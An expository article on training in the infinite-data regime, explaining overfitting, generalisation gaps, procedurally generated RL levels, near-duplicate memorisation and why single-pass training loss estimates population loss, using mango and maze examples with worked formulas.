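# The infinite-data regime in language model training, and agents that never repeat an episode as a model of it

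## Training examples, epochs and episodes

In the infinite-data regime, every training example is new, so a model never learns twice from the same text, image or game. Researchers often assume that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, spend most of their training close to this regime. People who study small game-playing agents can imitate it by having a program build a new game level for every attempt.

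### Samples, loss and gradient steps

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory with mangoes at the Groningen market. A buyer wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). The mangoes already bought and eaten make up the training sample. The training distribution gives a probability to every combination of colour, softness and verdict that the market could offer. Nobody can write this distribution down. The theory assumes only that every mango, past or future, is an independent draw from it.

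(Statisticians use "sample" for the whole list of mangoes. Machine-learning researchers often use it for a single example, and that is its sense in "fresh sample", an example drawn independently of everything the model has learned so far.)

A loss is a number that grows as an output gets worse. For mangoes it can be as crude as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Two averages of it matter:

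$$L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h, z_i), \qquad L_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(h, z)]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the training examples, $D$ is the training distribution and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The training loss, $L_S$, is the average loss over the training sample. The population loss, $L_D$, is the average over the whole distribution, and it is the one a buyer of the model cares about. Researchers can calculate only the training loss directly, so they estimate the population loss by keeping some examples out of training and averaging the loss on those. Subtracting the training loss from this average, called the held-out loss or test loss, gives an estimate of the generalisation gap, $L_D - L_S$.

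Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ might predict $y$ as $w$ times $x$, starting at $w = 1$. Given the training example $x = 2$, $y = 6$, it outputs 2, and its squared-error loss is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (2-6) \times 2 = -16$, so increasing $w$ slightly would reduce the loss. A gradient step moves the weight a small distance in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is $1 + 0.05 \times 16 = 1.8$, the output is 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A small enough step is sure to lower the loss only on the examples used to compute it. On other examples, it may raise the loss. For $x = 1$, $y = 1$, this step raises it from 0 to 0.64. A language model has billions of weights, and each step averages over a large batch of examples, but the arithmetic is similar.

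An epoch is one full pass through a fixed training set. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, trained a small language model on 45 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. One pass through the set took 6,500 gradient steps, and the run lasted 65,000 steps, or ten epochs. That was modest for the time; Komatsuzaki lists 40 epochs for BERT and 100 for the original GPT, two well-known language models of 2018.

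### How a language model learns

Text supplies its own labels. Cut a sentence off at any point, and the next token is the right answer to the question of what comes next. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), with the sign turned round so that lower is better, the objective is

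$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a text of $T$ tokens and $x_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which this is all that happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a "base model" that contains broad information. Developers then use post-training to refine it for use. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four smaller ones on 22 trillion. The team then ran a stage it calls mid-training, which used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text for the largest model. Mid-training keeps the same objective, so it is probably best thought of as the last part of pretraining.

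Post-training has two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to demonstrations, such as a request followed by a good answer, and counts only the answer's tokens. Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train a separate version for each of five domains (including search and tool use), then merged the versions' weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

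### Reinforcement learning in one maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, placed a reinforcement learning agent in an eight-by-eight maze containing a goal object, such as a red cross. At every step the agent receives a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Its policy is the function that turns the picture into a probability for each move. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, and every other move gives −0.1. An episode runs from a starting position until the agent reaches the goal or has taken 200 steps.

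The return of an episode is its total reward. If the agent reaches the goal in five moves, the return is $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. If it takes twenty moves, the return is −0.9, and if it never arrives, the return is −20. These figures leave out the discount that the training algorithm applies to later rewards. The agent isn't told which move was correct at any junction. The algorithm uses only the rewards to make moves with better-than-expected results more likely.

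A level is one particular layout, such as a maze, and an agent can play a thousand episodes in it. Brown and Young avoid this repetition through procedural generation, in which a program makes the levels at random. The program makes each cell a wall with probability 0.2, discards any maze with unreachable free cells, and places the agent and the goal in random free cells. Every episode then takes place in a new maze. The experimenter wrote this program, which is the training distribution, and can draw new mazes from it for as long as the computers run.

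In reinforcement learning, "epoch" has a narrower meaning. Brown and Young use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with ten epochs per update. The algorithm collects a batch of recent moves, passes over it ten times and then discards it. The agent therefore learns from the same moves several times, but it never repeats an episode because each maze is new.

### Overfitting

Suppose the mango buyer has tasted 100 mangoes, and that 60 percent of the mangoes on the market are bad. A crude model stores the colour, softness and verdict for each one. If a new mango matches a stored one exactly, the model returns the stored verdict, and otherwise it returns "good". Colour and softness are real numbers, so the 101st mango will almost certainly not match any stored mango, and the model will output "good" and be wrong with probability 0.6. The training loss is 0 and the population loss is 0.6, so the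 generalisation gap is 0.6. A simpler rule, such as "good if the softness is between 0.4 and 0.7", might misjudge eight of the 100 and about the same share of new mangoes, so it would fit the training data worse but predict new mangoes much better.

The table is an extreme case of memorisation, which means storing particular examples instead of a rule that covers new ones. The broader term for this failure is overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples much better than it fits new ones from the same source.

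Neural networks can do the same thing on a large scale. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. The labels then had no relation to the photographs, yet an image network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set. On the test photographs it scored 9.78 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Repetition made this possible, because the random labels stayed the same from epoch to epoch and the network began to fit them after going through the set several times.

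A model can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent on the training photographs, and it scored between 86 and 89 percent on the test photographs, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting were used. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss this as benign interpolation. They argue that current explanations, which appeal to some kind of simplicity in the trained model, lack a theorem connecting that simplicity with success on new data. When the labels are noisy, some gap between training loss and population loss is unavoidable for a model that fits perfectly. If even the best possible classifier misjudges a share $q$ of mangoes, a model with zero training loss has a population loss, and therefore a gap, of at least $q$, however many mangoes the buyer has eaten.

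Agents overfit to their training levels much as classifiers overfit to their training photographs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on fixed sets of procedurally generated mazes and then tested them on new mazes from the same generator. With 1,000 training mazes, the agents scored 92 percent on the training mazes and 68 percent on the new ones. Even with 16,000, they scored 99 percent on the training mazes and only 87 percent on the new ones.

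The gap between training and test scores should be read alongside the scores themselves. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a model that performs at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero.

### Two meanings of generalisation

All the tests so far used new examples from the training distribution, such as more mangoes from the same market or more mazes from the same program. Success on these is in-distribution generalisation, and the generalisation gap measures how far a model falls short of it. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder, because the inputs come from a distribution other than the one used in training. For example, the buyer may travel to a country where good mangoes stay green, or someone may put the maze agent in a building that the program could never have produced. A low held-out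 loss is very weak evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the held-out examples also came from the training distribution.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated video game levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator and on levels designed by people. For some games, the agents did well on the new generated levels. Their results on the human-designed levels depended heavily on how the generator worked.

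In that case it was still clear what counted as success, because the agents had to win the game. Brown and Young set up tests in which training leaves this unclear. They took agents that had learned to reach a single object and put them in mazes with two objects, some in colours or shapes that never occurred in training. An agent trained to reach a red cross might have to choose between a black cross and a red ring. The goal had always been both red and a cross during training, so the agent's rewards did not favour either choice, and training on more mazes of the same kind would not change that.

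Overfitting appears where examples repeat. The table of 100 mangoes scores perfectly on the training sample because it is tested on the same 100 mangoes, and Zhang's network needed several passes over its data to learn the random labels. Without repetition, results can be quite different. When Cobbe and colleagues gave their agents a new maze in every episode, training and test scores were both about 99 percent. Komatsuzaki ran a counterpart to the ten-epoch experiment, training for the same 65,000 steps but in a single pass over 450 million tokens. After only about 20,000 steps, this run matched the best loss from ten passes over the smaller dataset.

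Researchers now choose deliberately between repeating examples and drawing new ones. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment run both ways, once with a fixed set of 20,000 sequences reused in every epoch and once with 20,000 sequences drawn afresh at the start of each epoch. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave an agent more recorded episodes than it would have time to train on, so none repeated. The agent learned by imitating an expert's recorded moves, not from reward. They called this set-up the infinite-data regime and described it as a common assumption in language model training. The same description therefore covers a small agent and a very large language model, and how useful it is depends on what changes when no example repeats.

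## What the infinite-data regime is and is not

A model trains in the infinite-data regime when each of its training examples is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution and used in only one gradient step.

"Infinite" describes the supply of examples, not the number used in training. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compares two ways of training image classifiers for the same number of gradient steps. In the Real World, a network goes through 50,000 images 100 times. In the Ideal World, it goes through 5 million images once. The paper uses an infinity sign in place of the Ideal World's training set size, which in practice means that the supply of images did not run out before training stopped.

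CIFAR-10 has far fewer than 5 million photographs, so Nakkiran and colleagues used a generative model to produce similar pictures and a second network to label them. The training distribution is therefore whatever the generator produces, and even unlimited fresh samples would not include a kind of photograph that the generator cannot make.

A shuffled archive works as well as a generator if training stops before the archive runs out. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) defines the infinite-data regime in a footnote as the case where training uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains.

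What the generator and the archive have in common is independence. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, writes the condition as

$$(x_t, y_t) \perp w_t \mid \theta^*$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the example for step $t$, $w_t$ is the weights just before that step, and $\theta^*$ is the true process that generates the data. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Someone who already knew the process exactly would learn nothing more about the next example by inspecting the weights. On a second pass this fails, because the example has already helped to set the weights.

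### Situations that resemble it

Training is in the infinite-data regime if the learner uses each example only once, regardless of the dataset's size. A buyer who learns once from each of a hundred mangoes meets this condition, but a model that reads a corpus of 15 trillion tokens twice does not.

A single epoch is not enough either if the data contain copies, as web text does, or if some parts are repeated more often than others. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model, on 1.4 trillion tokens from a mixture of sources. Although the whole corpus was larger than that, the run went through the largest web source, which supplied 45 percent of the mixture, 1.24 times, and through Wikipedia 3.4 times. If each source ran to its end before starting again, about 9 percent of the training tokens were repeats. The footnote's test does not detect this repetition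 because it compares only two totals.

Unlimited compute on a fixed dataset is nearly the opposite of the infinite-data regime. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a Real World network mostly stops changing once its training error is near zero, while the Ideal World network keeps improving. They end each comparison when the Real World network reaches 1 percent training error, because the two must diverge after that.

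The infinite-data regime does not cover adversarial online learning, even when every example is new. In that setting, an opponent chooses the examples, possibly after studying the learner. For example, a fruit seller who has worked out a buyer's rule could always hand over a mango that the rule misjudges. No mango appears twice, but each one depends on the buyer's current rule, which violates Aitchison's condition.

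Even when every example is new, the distribution the examples come from can change during training. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* describes a small network that had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples before it. In one curriculum, the share of sequences that required the last symbol fell steadily from 90 percent at the start of training to 50 percent at the end. A network that always copied the last symbol would therefore score about 90 percent early on and 50 percent later. Drawing new sequences does not prevent this, because population loss is an average over a distribution, and the curriculum changes that distribution.

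Researchers use the term more loosely than this. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues trained models on up to 8.6 years of recorded play from the video game *Bleeding Edge*. They define the regime strictly, as training in which no datapoint is used more than once, but they also cite a finding that training for up to four epochs makes a negligible difference. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) allows such repetition in its definition of a "data-abundant" regime. A run qualifies with about 20 tokens of unique data per weight, or with about 5 per weight repeated up to four times, on the ground that the repetition raises loss by only 0.5 percent.

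That seems reasonable for predicting the loss of a large run, but it is a poor guide to memorisation, because a model could store a few thousand documents word for word without much changing its average loss over trillions of tokens.

### Counting repeats

Suppose that an agent plays in an empty five-by-five grid with two different objects, say a key and a door. A program places the agent and the objects on three distinct squares at random at the start of every episode. There are 25 squares for the agent, 24 for the key and 23 for the door, so the number of possible starts is

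$$25 \times 24 \times 23 = 13{,}800$$

Over 10 million episodes, the agent sees each start about 725 times. It has probably seen them all after about 140,000 episodes, or 1.4 percent of the run.

The independence condition still holds when starts repeat, because the program picks each start without regard to the weights. Each start is a fresh sample in the technical sense, and the agent's average score in training is a fair estimate of its score on further episodes from the same program. But the agent could get that score from a table of 13,800 entries, without learning a general rule. Held-out episodes could not reveal this, because each would begin from a start already in the table.

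Now suppose that the program can make 100 million levels, all equally likely, and that the agent plays one million episodes. With $n$ draws from $M$ possibilities, and $n$ much smaller than $M$, the expected number of draws that repeat an earlier one is roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{2M} = \frac{(10^6)^2}{2 \times 10^8} = 5{,}000$$

That is 0.5 percent of the episodes. The first repeat probably comes early, since the chance of at least one passes a half after about 11,800 episodes, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. So it is false that this agent never repeats a level, but the error hardly matters because the agent has met only about 1 percent of the levels, and a table of them would be useless in 99 out of 100 new episodes.

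(It matters slightly more if the 100 million levels are themselves a stored sample from a program that could make many more. The store is then a training set, and the 5,000 repeats are second uses of training examples. Shuffling the store and working through it once would remove them.)

An algorithm can also reuse data from a new episode, as Brown and Young's does when it passes over each batch of moves ten times. In the one-weight example, a gradient step cut the loss from 16 to 5.76. If the training example was a fresh draw, 16 is an unbiased estimate of the population loss at the old weight. But 5.76 is a biased estimate at the new weight, because the step moved the weight to reduce the loss on that same example.

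By the strict definition, then, the algorithm is outside the regime from the second pass onwards. But if we count a whole level as the example, instead of a single move, the agent never returns to an old example. The level is also the better unit because the program that makes the levels stays the same, while the moves come from the agent's own policy, so their distribution changes as the agent learns. An agent that imitates recordings of an expert, like the one that Lampinen and colleagues trained, does not have this problem, because its actions don't change the recordings.

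### Identical inputs with different labels

In truly endless data, the same readings would recur, and if they can come with different outcomes, no rule based on them could get every example right. Finite datasets usually hide this because the same readings rarely appear twice. Suppose the mango buyer measures colour and softness to three decimal places, which gives about a million possible pairs of readings. If the readings are spread evenly, the chance that at least two of 100 mangoes share the same pair is about 1 in 200. The buyer can therefore nearly always find a rule that gets all 100 right, if only by memorising them.

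With an endless supply, every pair of readings that can occur will occur again and again. Colour and softness do not settle how a mango tastes, so the verdicts will differ. Say that 70 percent of the mangoes with one particular pair of readings are good and 30 percent are bad. The buyer has to give all of them the same verdict, and the best available is "good", which is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the buyer gives a probability instead and pays the negative logarithm, the best answer is 0.7, and the average loss is

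$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

No amount of further data will lower it. Zero loss was possible on 100 mangoes only because the sample was too small to contain a contradiction.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect that, in the limit of very large networks that fit a finite training set perfectly, a network's output on new inputs will behave like a random draw from the true labels. For these mangoes it would output "good" 70 percent of the time and be wrong in $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42$ percent of cases. The Ideal World network would approach the best fixed verdict, which is always "good", and be wrong in 30 percent.

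In text, contradictions of this kind turn up without any thought experiment. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which may continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". A large training set can contain the same context many times with different next tokens. The average loss then splits into two parts:

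$$\text{loss} = H + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the next token is given the context. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from the true frequencies $p$. It is never negative, so training can shrink it but cannot bring the loss below $H$. If the four continuations were equally common and no others occurred, $H$ would be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Hoffmann and colleagues include a constant of this kind in the formula they fitted to more than 400 training runs and interpret it as the entropy of natural text.

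The thought experiment also shows why the definition has to include a distribution. When the same input can have different labels, the best output depends on how often each label occurs, so infinite data cannot be defined as the model having seen every possible input. If the buyer moves to a market where only 40 percent of the mangoes with those same readings are good, the best verdict changes to "bad", although the buyer has seen such readings countless times.

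A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour, can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, so no training run will come anywhere near drawing the same one twice by chance. But if a network gives practically the same output for two photographs that differ in one pixel, the two are nearly the same input for that network, and different labels on them conflict just as they would on an exact repeat.

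### What counts as the same example

If two documents differ in one word, a program that removes only identical documents will keep both, and a model that reads each of them once has formally never repeated an example.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much a language model memorizes from such near copies. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens, hid ten copies of each in a different book, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the 100 books for one epoch. They tried to tell from the model's loss which sequences had been in the books. Their score is the chance that this test ranks a sequence from the books above one from outside, so guessing would score 0.5.

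| What the book contained | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, nine of them with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, nine of them with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

The versions with four replacements left almost as strong a trace as exact copies. When Shilov and colleagues spread the four replacements evenly over the sequence, the score hardly changed, but the versions no longer shared the run of 50 identical tokens that many deduplication programs look for. Such a program would count ten different examples even though the model had in effect trained on nearly the same one ten times. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* similarly reports that near copies with 10 percent of the text changed keep 60 to 80 percent of their effect on memorisation.

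Developers define overlap between texts differently. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* notes that in the GPT-4 report OpenAI looks for 50 shared characters, while in the Llama 3 report Meta looks for eight shared tokens in a row. The paper argues that the definition should match the consequences one cares about.

This also applies to agents, though the relevant repetition can be harder to see. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the agent had to find out by intervention which of five variables influenced which, then use what it learned to raise one of them. Each episode drew new strengths for these influences from a continuous range, so no two episodes were identical. But in training there were only 1,277 possible patterns of which variable influenced which.

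The agents were tested on patterns of influences that never occurred in training. Those trained on all 1,277 patterns came close to the best possible reward. Those trained on 428 did worse, and those trained on 195 overfitted substantially as training went on. The restrictions that reduced the number of patterns also made them less varied, so the number alone may not explain the result. No agent in any of the three conditions saw the same episode twice, but all of them saw the same few hundred or thousand patterns over and over. Whether they repeated examples therefore depends on whether an example is an episode or a pattern. For learning a strategy that works on new patterns, the number of patterns is probably the count that matters.

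## Why fresh data removes the gap between training and test performance

A model's loss on an example it has not yet learned from is a test loss. In the infinite-data regime, every training example is new to the model when the loss on it is computed, so the loss that researchers record during training is already a test loss. Aitchison gives a short proof of this.

### The proof

Write $w_t$ for the weights just before step $t$ and $z_t$ for the example used in that step, input and label together. The weights depend on the random starting point and on the earlier examples $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$, but not on $z_t$. Someone who knows $w_t$ therefore still has to treat $z_t$ as an ordinary draw from the training distribution $D$. Averaging the loss over everything that $z_t$ might turn out to be gives

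$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(w_t, z_t) \mid w_t] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\ell(w_t, z)] = L_D(w_t)$$

The left side is the average loss that the training log would show for these weights, and the right side is their population loss. The same reasoning works for the gradient, written $\nabla$, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(w_t, z_t) \mid w_t] = \nabla L_D(w_t)$$

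This requires a loss for which one can swap the derivative and the average, which is rarely a problem. A single step can still raise the population loss, because the gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the population gradient. On average, though, the steps point downhill on the population loss. Aitchison concludes that, with a small enough step size, training finds a local optimum of the population loss, where no small change to the weights would reduce it.

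On a second pass, the first equality fails because the weights already depend on $z_t$. Suppose the mango buyer reuses the same 100 mangoes and picks one at random for each step. Averaging over the pick gives the training loss $L_S(w_t)$, so the steps now lead towards its minimum instead.

The two minima can be far apart. If each pair of readings occurs only once in the sample, the buyer gets the lowest training loss by giving probability 1 to the verdict on the one mango with those readings, even if 30 percent of all such mangoes are bad. Aitchison identifies overfitting with this overconfidence. He cites the pretrained GPT-4 of 2023 as evidence that single-pass training avoids it. That model's next-token probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that tokens it gave a 70 percent chance came up about 70 percent of the time.

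In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) study how much a second pass over the training data can hurt in the worst case among convex problems, where every local optimum is also the best one overall. After one pass over $n$ examples with the standard step size, the population loss is within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible. After a second pass, it can be a constant amount above the best, regardless of $n$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, the excess loss would rise from 0.01 to 1. They designed these problems to produce overfitting, with sharp creases in the loss and many more weights than examples, and language models tolerate a few repeats far better. But the result rules out a general theorem that a little repetition is harmless.

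### Predicting with a running mean

Suppose that a program draws numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean $\mu$ that the learner doesn't know. The learner predicts each number before seeing it, using the mean of the numbers so far, and the loss is the squared error. When a new number arrives, the learner updates the mean:

$$m_{n+1} = m_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,(x_{n+1} - m_n)$$

This is a gradient step on the squared error, with a step size that shrinks as the numbers accumulate.

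The mean of $n$ numbers has variance $1/n$ around $\mu$. A new draw has variance 1 around $\mu$ and is independent of the running mean, so the two variances add, and the expected squared error is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n}$$

An old draw is different because it is part of the mean. Each old number pulls the mean towards itself with weight $1/n$, which takes $2/n$ off the expected squared error and leaves

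$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With $n = 10$, the learner's expected error is 1.1 on a new number and 0.9 on one of the ten old ones. Even predicting $\mu$ exactly would give an expected error of 1.

When the eleventh number arrives, the learner's expected loss on it is 1.1. This equals its population loss, so there is no gap, but the learner is still 0.1 worse than the best predictor. After only one number, its expected loss on the next was 2, also with no gap. A gap of zero therefore means that the training loss is a fair measure of the model, even if the model is poor.

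The figure of 0.9 needs careful interpretation because the learner has used each of the ten numbers only once. Training loss can mean the loss recorded just before the model learns from each example, or the finished model's loss when it is run on those examples again. Fresh data removes the gap between the recorded loss and the test loss. With the re-measured loss, the running mean still has a gap of $2/n$, which approaches zero only as $n$ grows.

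Language models behave similarly. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, ran finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. In one set of runs, models with 610 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens with no repeats, did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen, and better on some later ones. When the step size fell sharply after 70 percent of the run, the re-measured loss was lowest for batches from before the fall. The whole effect shrank as the amount of text per weight increased, much as $2/n$ does.

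When the gap is re-measured after training, the model can also do worse on its training examples than on new data. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed convex problems in which a single pass brings the population loss close to the best possible but leaves the model with a far higher loss on its own training examples. A large gap in either direction is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on new data.

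Researchers who fit scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and data, rely on the loss recorded during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) averages this loss over recent steps to reduce noise, and reports that the average matched the held-out loss roughly to within the held-out loss's sampling error, about 0.001 to 0.002. *Predictable Scale* (2025) follows Hoffmann and colleagues in treating the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the held-out loss. In its search over step sizes and batch sizes, the same setting gave the lowest value of both losses. At that setting, the training loss was 2.279 and the held-out loss was 2.038. This difference is much too large to be sampling error, and overfitting would have made the held-out loss higher, so the held-out text was probably easier to predict. If so, the comparison supports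 using training loss to rank settings, but does not test whether the two losses agree when the training and held-out text come from the same distribution.

### Where the remaining error comes from

The running mean's extra 0.1 has to come from somewhere, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the standard way of dividing such errors up. Let $h^*$ be the best possible predictor, $h_F$ the best one in the family that the learner searches, $h_S$ the one in that family with the lowest training loss, and $\tilde{h}$ the one that the learner actually ends up with. Then

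$$L_D(\tilde{h}) - L_D(h^*) = \underbrace{L_D(h_F) - L_D(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L_D(h_S) - L_D(h_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L_D(\tilde{h}) - L_D(h_S)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

where each term is an average over possible training samples.

Suppose a mango buyer considers only rules of the form "good if the softness is between $a$ and $b$". These rules ignore colour, and the error this causes is approximation error. The values of $a$ and $b$ that work best on 100 mangoes won't be quite the best for the whole market, which adds estimation error. If the buyer stops searching before finding the best values for the 100, that adds optimisation error. A larger family of rules reduces the approximation error but usually increases the estimation error, while more mangoes reduce the estimation error.

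*The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (Grangier and Iter, 2021) splits a language model's loss into the entropy of the text, approximation error and estimation error. With a large enough model and enough data, the loss approaches the entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula also has a constant for entropy, plus one term that shrinks as the number of weights grows and another that shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Both terms shrink more slowly than one over a square root, so halving either takes more than four times as many weights or tokens. A model can therefore have no gap between training and test loss while its loss is still well above the entropy.

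With an endless supply of fresh examples, the same error can be classed as either estimation error or optimisation error. The running mean after ten draws is exactly the prediction with the lowest training loss on those ten numbers, so its extra loss of 0.1 can be classed entirely as estimation error. But the learner has also taken ten steps down the population loss without reaching the minimum, so the same 0.1 can equally be classed as optimisation error. Drawing more numbers reduces it in either case.

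Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the learner runs out of examples first, and large-scale if it runs out of computing time first. In a large-scale problem, careful optimisation on a few examples can be a waste. They compared four gradient methods on convex problems and found that those using one example per step were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the lowest population loss for a given amount of computing. These methods need a number of steps inversely proportional to the permitted error and, to a first approximation, independent of the size of the training set. The running mean behaves the same way, since halving its extra error takes twice as many draws. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind the exact rates, but the distinction explains why training loss on fresh data depends largely on how fast a model learns.

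### A guarantee from the losses along the way

Aitchison's equality holds on average, so a single recorded loss can be far from that average. The recorded losses also belong to different models, since the weights change after every step. *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, shows how to still get a generalization guarantee from these losses.

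At each step, take the difference between the current model's population loss and its loss on the new example. Whatever happened before, this difference averages zero, so over a long run the positive and negative ones mostly cancel. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} L_D(h_{t-1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(h_{t-1}, z_t) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

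where $h_{t-1}$ is the model just before it learns from example $z_t$. For example, suppose that a buyer judges 10,000 mangoes in turn, revises the rule after each one and gets 12 percent wrong. The square root comes to about 0.03 for $\delta = 0.01$. With 99 percent confidence, then, the rules used along the way have an average population error below about 15 percent. The formula does not contain the number of weights, so the guarantee is as good for a huge model as for a small one. (It does need the fresh draws. Vansover-Hager and colleagues write that such arguments "collapse immediately after the first pass".)

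The buyer still needs a single rule to use at the market. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the buyer can average the predictions of all the models produced during training, because the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the models' losses. For the running means based on one to ten numbers, the expected loss on a new draw averages 1.29. The expected loss is 1.17 for the average of the ten means and 1.10 for the last mean alone.

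This averaging does not work when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. But at least one of the rules must do at least as well as the rules do on average. To pick one, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues score each rule on the examples that came after it and penalize rules that have few such examples left. This makes the margin of error somewhat wider.

Developers usually keep the last model, which neither method does. The last model is often the best, as it is for the running mean, but this theorem does not guarantee that. A developer can measure the last model's loss on one more batch of fresh examples, which by Aitchison's argument gives an unbiased estimate of its expected loss.

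### Reused and fresh images

Before single-pass training became standard for large language models, Nakkiran and colleagues asked how much the study of fresh data could explain about networks that reuse theirs. In their comparison of 100 passes over 50,000 images with one pass over 5 million, both networks had the same architecture. They split the test error of the network that reused its images into two parts:

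$$\text{test error with reused images} = \text{test error with fresh images} + \text{gap between the two}$$

The network trained on fresh images has no ordinary generalisation gap, so its error depends only on how well it has learned so far. If a network that reuses its data has nearly the same test error, it does well on new images mainly because it would have learned quickly from fresh ones.

For image classifiers, the last term, the difference between the two test errors, was often small. Nakkiran and colleagues found close agreement even when the images were real photographs of dogs and birds rather than samples from a generative model. The agreement was surprising because the networks that reused images ended with almost no training error, and so had a large gap between training and test error. Convolutional networks, which have some of the structure of images built in, beat plain networks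 on test images and also learned faster in the fresh-data runs.

The agreement holds for the share of wrong answers but not for the logarithmic loss. The reused network's test loss diverged from the fresh network's, as one would expect if repetition makes a network overconfident. The agreement also fails for some kinds of model, and Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample from linear regression. Such a case can arise when a learner has 1,000 unknown weights and 100 noise-free examples. It can fit all the examples exactly and still leave 900 directions in the space of weights undetermined. Rereading the examples will not help, but enough fresh ones would eventually fix all 1,000 weights.

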